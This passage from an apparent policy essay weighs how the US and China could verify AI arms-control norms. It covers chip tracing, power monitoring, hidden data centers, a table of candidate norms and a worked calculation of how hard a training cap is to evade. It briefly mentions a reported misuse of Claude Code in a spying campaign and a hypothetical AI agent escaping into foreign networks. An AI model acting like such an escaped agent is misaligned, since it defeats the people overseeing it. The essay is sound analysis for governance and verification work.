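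Space technology is the most persuasive case for the dead zone, because the same two countries first succeeded and then failed to reach agreement. In the 1960s American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Five episodes is a very small sample, and it isn't clear that any government badly wanted a treaty on motor vehicles.

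AI may also be too broad a category. Outsiders can't tell whether 100,000 chips are being used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks, but they can often tell that the chips are there. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, regardless of their warheads, because warheads were harder to check. A limit on all large training runs would similarly avoid the need to identify military AI, but it would also restrict civilian AI, which is much of the reason neither government wants it.

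Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behavior instead of capability. For example, Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, modeled on the 1972 naval accord. Each navy could use any software it liked, and the other could see whether the ship kept its distance. But a government would learn of a violation only after it had happened.

### What outsiders can see

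Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a good record for a trade that wasn't designed for arms control, but a million chips would fill ten data centers of 100,000 chips each.

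Large data centers also need a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A 2023 estimate found only about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. But each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the last year's, so after two years the same computing would need only about 51 megawatts. A government could also hide this demand by generating its own power off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough.

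"How to Catch a GPU" says a government would find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents completely, but doesn't rule it out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting that many chips on the seabed. The main obstacle is that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Spies would do best to watch the few factories that make large pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables, because a finished site would be much harder to find. A data center in an old mine would be easier to maintain than one on the seabed, and easier to disguise during construction.

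Human sources may be the most valuable because they can reveal what the computers are doing. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development" rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and usable within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of checks, notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still work if a developer spread its training across many small clusters. Such training would be hard to detect with satellites and site inspections. The paper also borrows nuclear inspectors' practice of checking a building's design for hidden rooms.

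A government can use satellites, spies and sales records now, without new technology or the other government's permission. Inspections require that permission, and devices that verify a chip's work without exposing the model require both permission and more engineering. The devices would also have to withstand a wealthy government's attempts to fool them.

### What software hides

A government could show inspectors a missile-warning system in which officers assess every alarm, then install different software that evening. Lamberth and Scharre regard this as the main weakness of inspecting military AI, because changing software is much faster than building a missile. Continuous monitoring would catch the change, but an ordinary update just before a war might then look like cheating. Engineers could build some rules permanently into hardware, but that would make repairs harder for both militaries.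 Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rival probably couldn't observe the role of AI in nuclear command at all.

A model's instructions are even easier to change. Operators can switch the same model from finding flaws in their own network to finding them in a foreign one on the same day, without any visible change to buildings, chips or power lines.

Stolen copies of a model are hard to find, because a thief leaves the original in place. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan in 2023, and nobody could take it back. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so inspectors can learn little about who is using a copy by counting chips. These limits make most rules on use hard to check, including some of the most attractive ones.

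### The candidates compared

The ratings below are rough judgments. The table lists the norms approximately from most to least likely to hold, and the last column describes what happens to a country that keeps its promise when the other doesn't.

| Norm | Gain to each side | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | If the other side breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear launches | Both avoid a war started by a machine | Very low today | Very low | Its own forces are still safer |
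| Models refuse to help with biological and chemical weapons | Both are safer from terrorists | Low | High for public models, low for secret ones | Terrorists still have fewer models to use |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Both avoid retaliation for accidents | Low to moderate, mainly avoiding embarrassment | Moderate, since damage abroad is often visible | Its own warnings still protect it |
| Safe distances for uncrewed ships | Both have fewer collisions | Low to moderate | High | It suffers harassment but can document it |
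| Review of autonomous weapons, with off switches | Both have fewer accidents | Low to moderate | Low | Its own weapons are still more reliable |
| Security against theft and criminal use | Both face fewer capable criminals | Moderate, if a state uses criminal hackers | Low | Its own models are still harder to steal |
| Tests before release | Both get safer products; China may learn more about testing | Moderate, through faster releases | High for public models if outsiders can repeat the tests, low for internal ones | It loses some time to competitors |
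| People handle nuclear warning and assessment | Both have a check on false alarms | Low now, higher if machines outperform people | Very low | It may react more slowly |
| Tests before publishing open weights | Washington gains more now, because Chinese models are mostly open | Moderate, through wider adoption | High, because publication is public | Dangerous models spread and nobody can recall them |
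| Notice of large training runs | Both face fewer surprises; Beijing probably learns more | Moderate | Moderate to high for the largest runs | It has revealed its plans |
| No attacks on nuclear command | China's smaller arsenal is safer; Washington faces a calmer rival | Low in peacetime, very high in war | Low for hidden software | Its deterrent is at risk, though defenses help |
| Human approval of every attack on the other's territory, satellites or command networks | Both avoid accidental wars | High where speed matters | High for the attack, very low for the approval | Its forces may respond too slowly |
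| No AI campaigns to overthrow governments | Beijing gains more, because it fears subversion more | Moderate to high | Low | It must rely on its own defenses |
| No attacks on data centers | Mostly the leader, now the United States | High near a breakthrough | High for missiles, low for hacking | It loses time and equipment |
| A share in the benefits of superintelligence | Mostly the country that is behind | High after one side dominates | High | It may have no way to respond |
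| Waiting period before AI builds its successors | Both lower the risk of losing control; China can catch up | Very high | Low | It falls months behind, perhaps decisively |
| Cap on AI training | Both lower the same risk; Washington gives up its chance to widen its lead | Very high | High for large sites, low for small ones | It may fall years behind |
| Ban on research toward superintelligence | As for the cap | Very high | Low, except through human sources | It loses knowledge as well as time |

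How likely a norm is to hold has little to do with how easily a breach could be detected. Human control of nuclear launches ranks first, although almost nobody could detect a breach. A training cap ranks lower, even though inspectors could catch the largest breaches. If the countries agreed to share the benefits of superintelligence, the trailing country would notice at once if payments stopped, but it might be too weak to respond.

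A few norms would be only modestly tempting to break, and violations would be fairly easy to see. For example, the US government can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it, and the Chinese government can try to get a public American model to explain how to grow a pathogen. These norms deserve more attention than they get, because each side could collect its own evidence without asking for inspections.

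### Finding 2,000 hidden chips

The training cap is the best norm to work through with numbers, because researchers have estimated the chance of detection. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines where a cheat could hide chips in the United States. A single group of 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts. Fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power for this to be less than 20% of their load, so inspectors would have a short list to search. A careful cheat would therefore divide the chips into 130 groups of 16 and could hide each group at any of about 235,000 sites.

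If inspectors chose sites at random, each visit would have a chance of 130 in 235,000, or about 0.055%, of finding a group. The chance that *n* visits all miss is then

(1 − 130/235,000)*ⁿ*

The chance of failure falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits. If the secret run takes two years, that is about 2,700 visits a year, consistent with the paper's figure of fewer than 3,000 for a 95% chance of success.

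The paper's rule is that cheating benefits a government only if the chance of escaping detection times the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the penalty. Suppose each country values the cap at 10, mainly because it lowers the risk of losing control of AI, and a cheat who is caught loses that 10 because the agreement ends. If a finished secret run is worth 100 and the chance of escaping detection is 5%, cheating has an expected gain of 0.05 × 100, or 5, and an expected loss of 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, so the government complies. It would cheat if the run were worth more than 190, and leaders who thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power might value it at far more than that.

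The calculation also favors the inspectors because it assumes a big training run. If the chips were H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed, 130 groups would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, some fifty times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. A run that barely exceeded the ceiling would need 40 chips, which would fit at three sites. The same 5,400 visits would have about a 7% chance of finding one of those sites. With a penalty of 10, cheating would then be worthwhile for any gain above about 0.75. MIRI's draft also allows undeclared clusters of up to 16 chips, so inspectors who found one would still have to prove that its owner had linked it to others.

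Human sources are also more likely to expose large violations than small ones. If one person at each site knew the secret and each had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody talked would be about 73% with 130 sites but only 3% with three. A training cap is therefore best at preventing large violations, but better algorithms would steadily make small ones more dangerous.

Inspections would also raise the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors would have to visit about eleven American sites every working day, and some of the inspectors would presumably be Chinese. Both governments would worry that visits to sites in their own country would allow industrial spying. If the cap failed despite the inspections, the country that had complied might have given up two years of progress.

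### "Beijing intends to cheat"

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on such agreements. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down, and because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies obey. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control.

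A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Dodge works, adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and often keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, detection alone would not protect the United States, because Washington might never impose the penalty in the worked example.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and had broken into roughly four of them. Four months earlier, China's premier had proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg also cite eleven Chinese organizations that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

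This shows that Beijing spies and that Chinese buyers look for ways around American controls. It doesn't show that China would break every agreement. China never agreed to those controls, and it seems to have partly kept its 2015 promise on commercial hacking while the threat of sanctions lasted. Versailles is also a mixed precedent. According to Coe and Vaynman, both Britain and France thought that intrusive inspections of Germany had worked, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other countries knew about the later violations but lacked the will to respond. The lesson is to agree beforehand on how to respond to violations, and to avoid deals in which a response would come too late.

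Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI nearly impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign. They say that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not suited to inspections or caps. Yet they prefer to deny China chips, cloud access and expertise, which also requires knowing where these things go. If a million chips can disappear from a treaty's records, they can also disappear from an export control system. Evasion would do less damage to an embargo, which would still slow China down, than to a treaty, which might then slow down only the United States.

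Their argument is convincing against a training cap that relied on trust, and against most limits on development today. It is much weaker against a warning channel. If Beijing promised to tell Washington about an escaped model, it couldn't gain much by cheating except by staying silent, which it can already do.

### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

Chinese leaders have their own reasons to suspect a trap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by a US-based critic of the chip controls, describes how American advocates first proposed managing access to computing power to prevent anyone from misusing AI, then came to focus on China. In April 2025 the US government banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits, so a Chinese official could easily conclude that meeting one American condition leads to another.

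The methods used to verify a training cap would also help Washington enforce its export controls. A list of every large Chinese cluster would show which companies had obtained restricted chips. In a crisis, the United States could also use the list to choose targets, and some American strategists openly favor threatening data centers. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gives China reason to fear such misuse.

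Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, warns that geopolitical confrontation could absorb AI governance entirely, and she wants Washington to stop viewing every part of it as containment. In the same collection, Qi Haotian says that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Qi thinks each acts partly out of fear and partly to change the military balance in its own favor. This account is more candid than those either government usually gives, and it suggests that reassurance alone would not end the competition.

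Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that could see everything but would report only whether each country was complying. This would solve the problem in principle, but the US government opposes a global inspectorate, and it is hard to think of an institution that both governments would trust with their most valuable secrets.

### Promises worth keeping alone

Some norms avoid the cheating problem because each country benefits from following them whatever the other does. In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander call such steps "parallel" actions, a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

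A norm doesn't need verification if each country would want to follow it even knowing that the other would break it. Whatever Beijing did, Washington would want people to decide on nuclear launches, because an American machine that started a war by mistake would be a disaster for Americans. It would also want American models to refuse to help terrorists make a pathogen. If an American AI agent escaped into Chinese networks, Washington would want to tell Beijing before Beijing retaliated. The same reasoning applies to China. Evidence of compliance with these norms would still be welcome.

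Morrow's finding that unilateral restraint is rare is a weaker objection here than it seems, because he studied wars, in which a side that held back usually gave its enemy an advantage. A country that refuses to automate its nuclear launches gives up almost nothing today, so Washington's habit of continuing to comply after others have stopped would not harm it.

Even if both governments would follow these rules anyway, an agreement would add a great deal for warnings, because the recipient has to know what a warning means. It would add less for human control of nuclear weapons, mainly a published standard that officials could cite if someone later proposed full automation. A government can also lose its reasons for following a norm on its own. For example, it might no longer see a benefit in having people assess missile warnings if machines became much better at it.

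Other norms make sense only if both countries comply, but they could be designed so that neither country risks much at once. The two governments might exchange monthly notices of large training runs, starting with runs that satellites and power records can confirm. A government that suspected cheating could stop sending notices, having lost only a few weeks of secrecy. A cap that required one country to shut down its largest projects on the first day would not limit that country's risk in this way.
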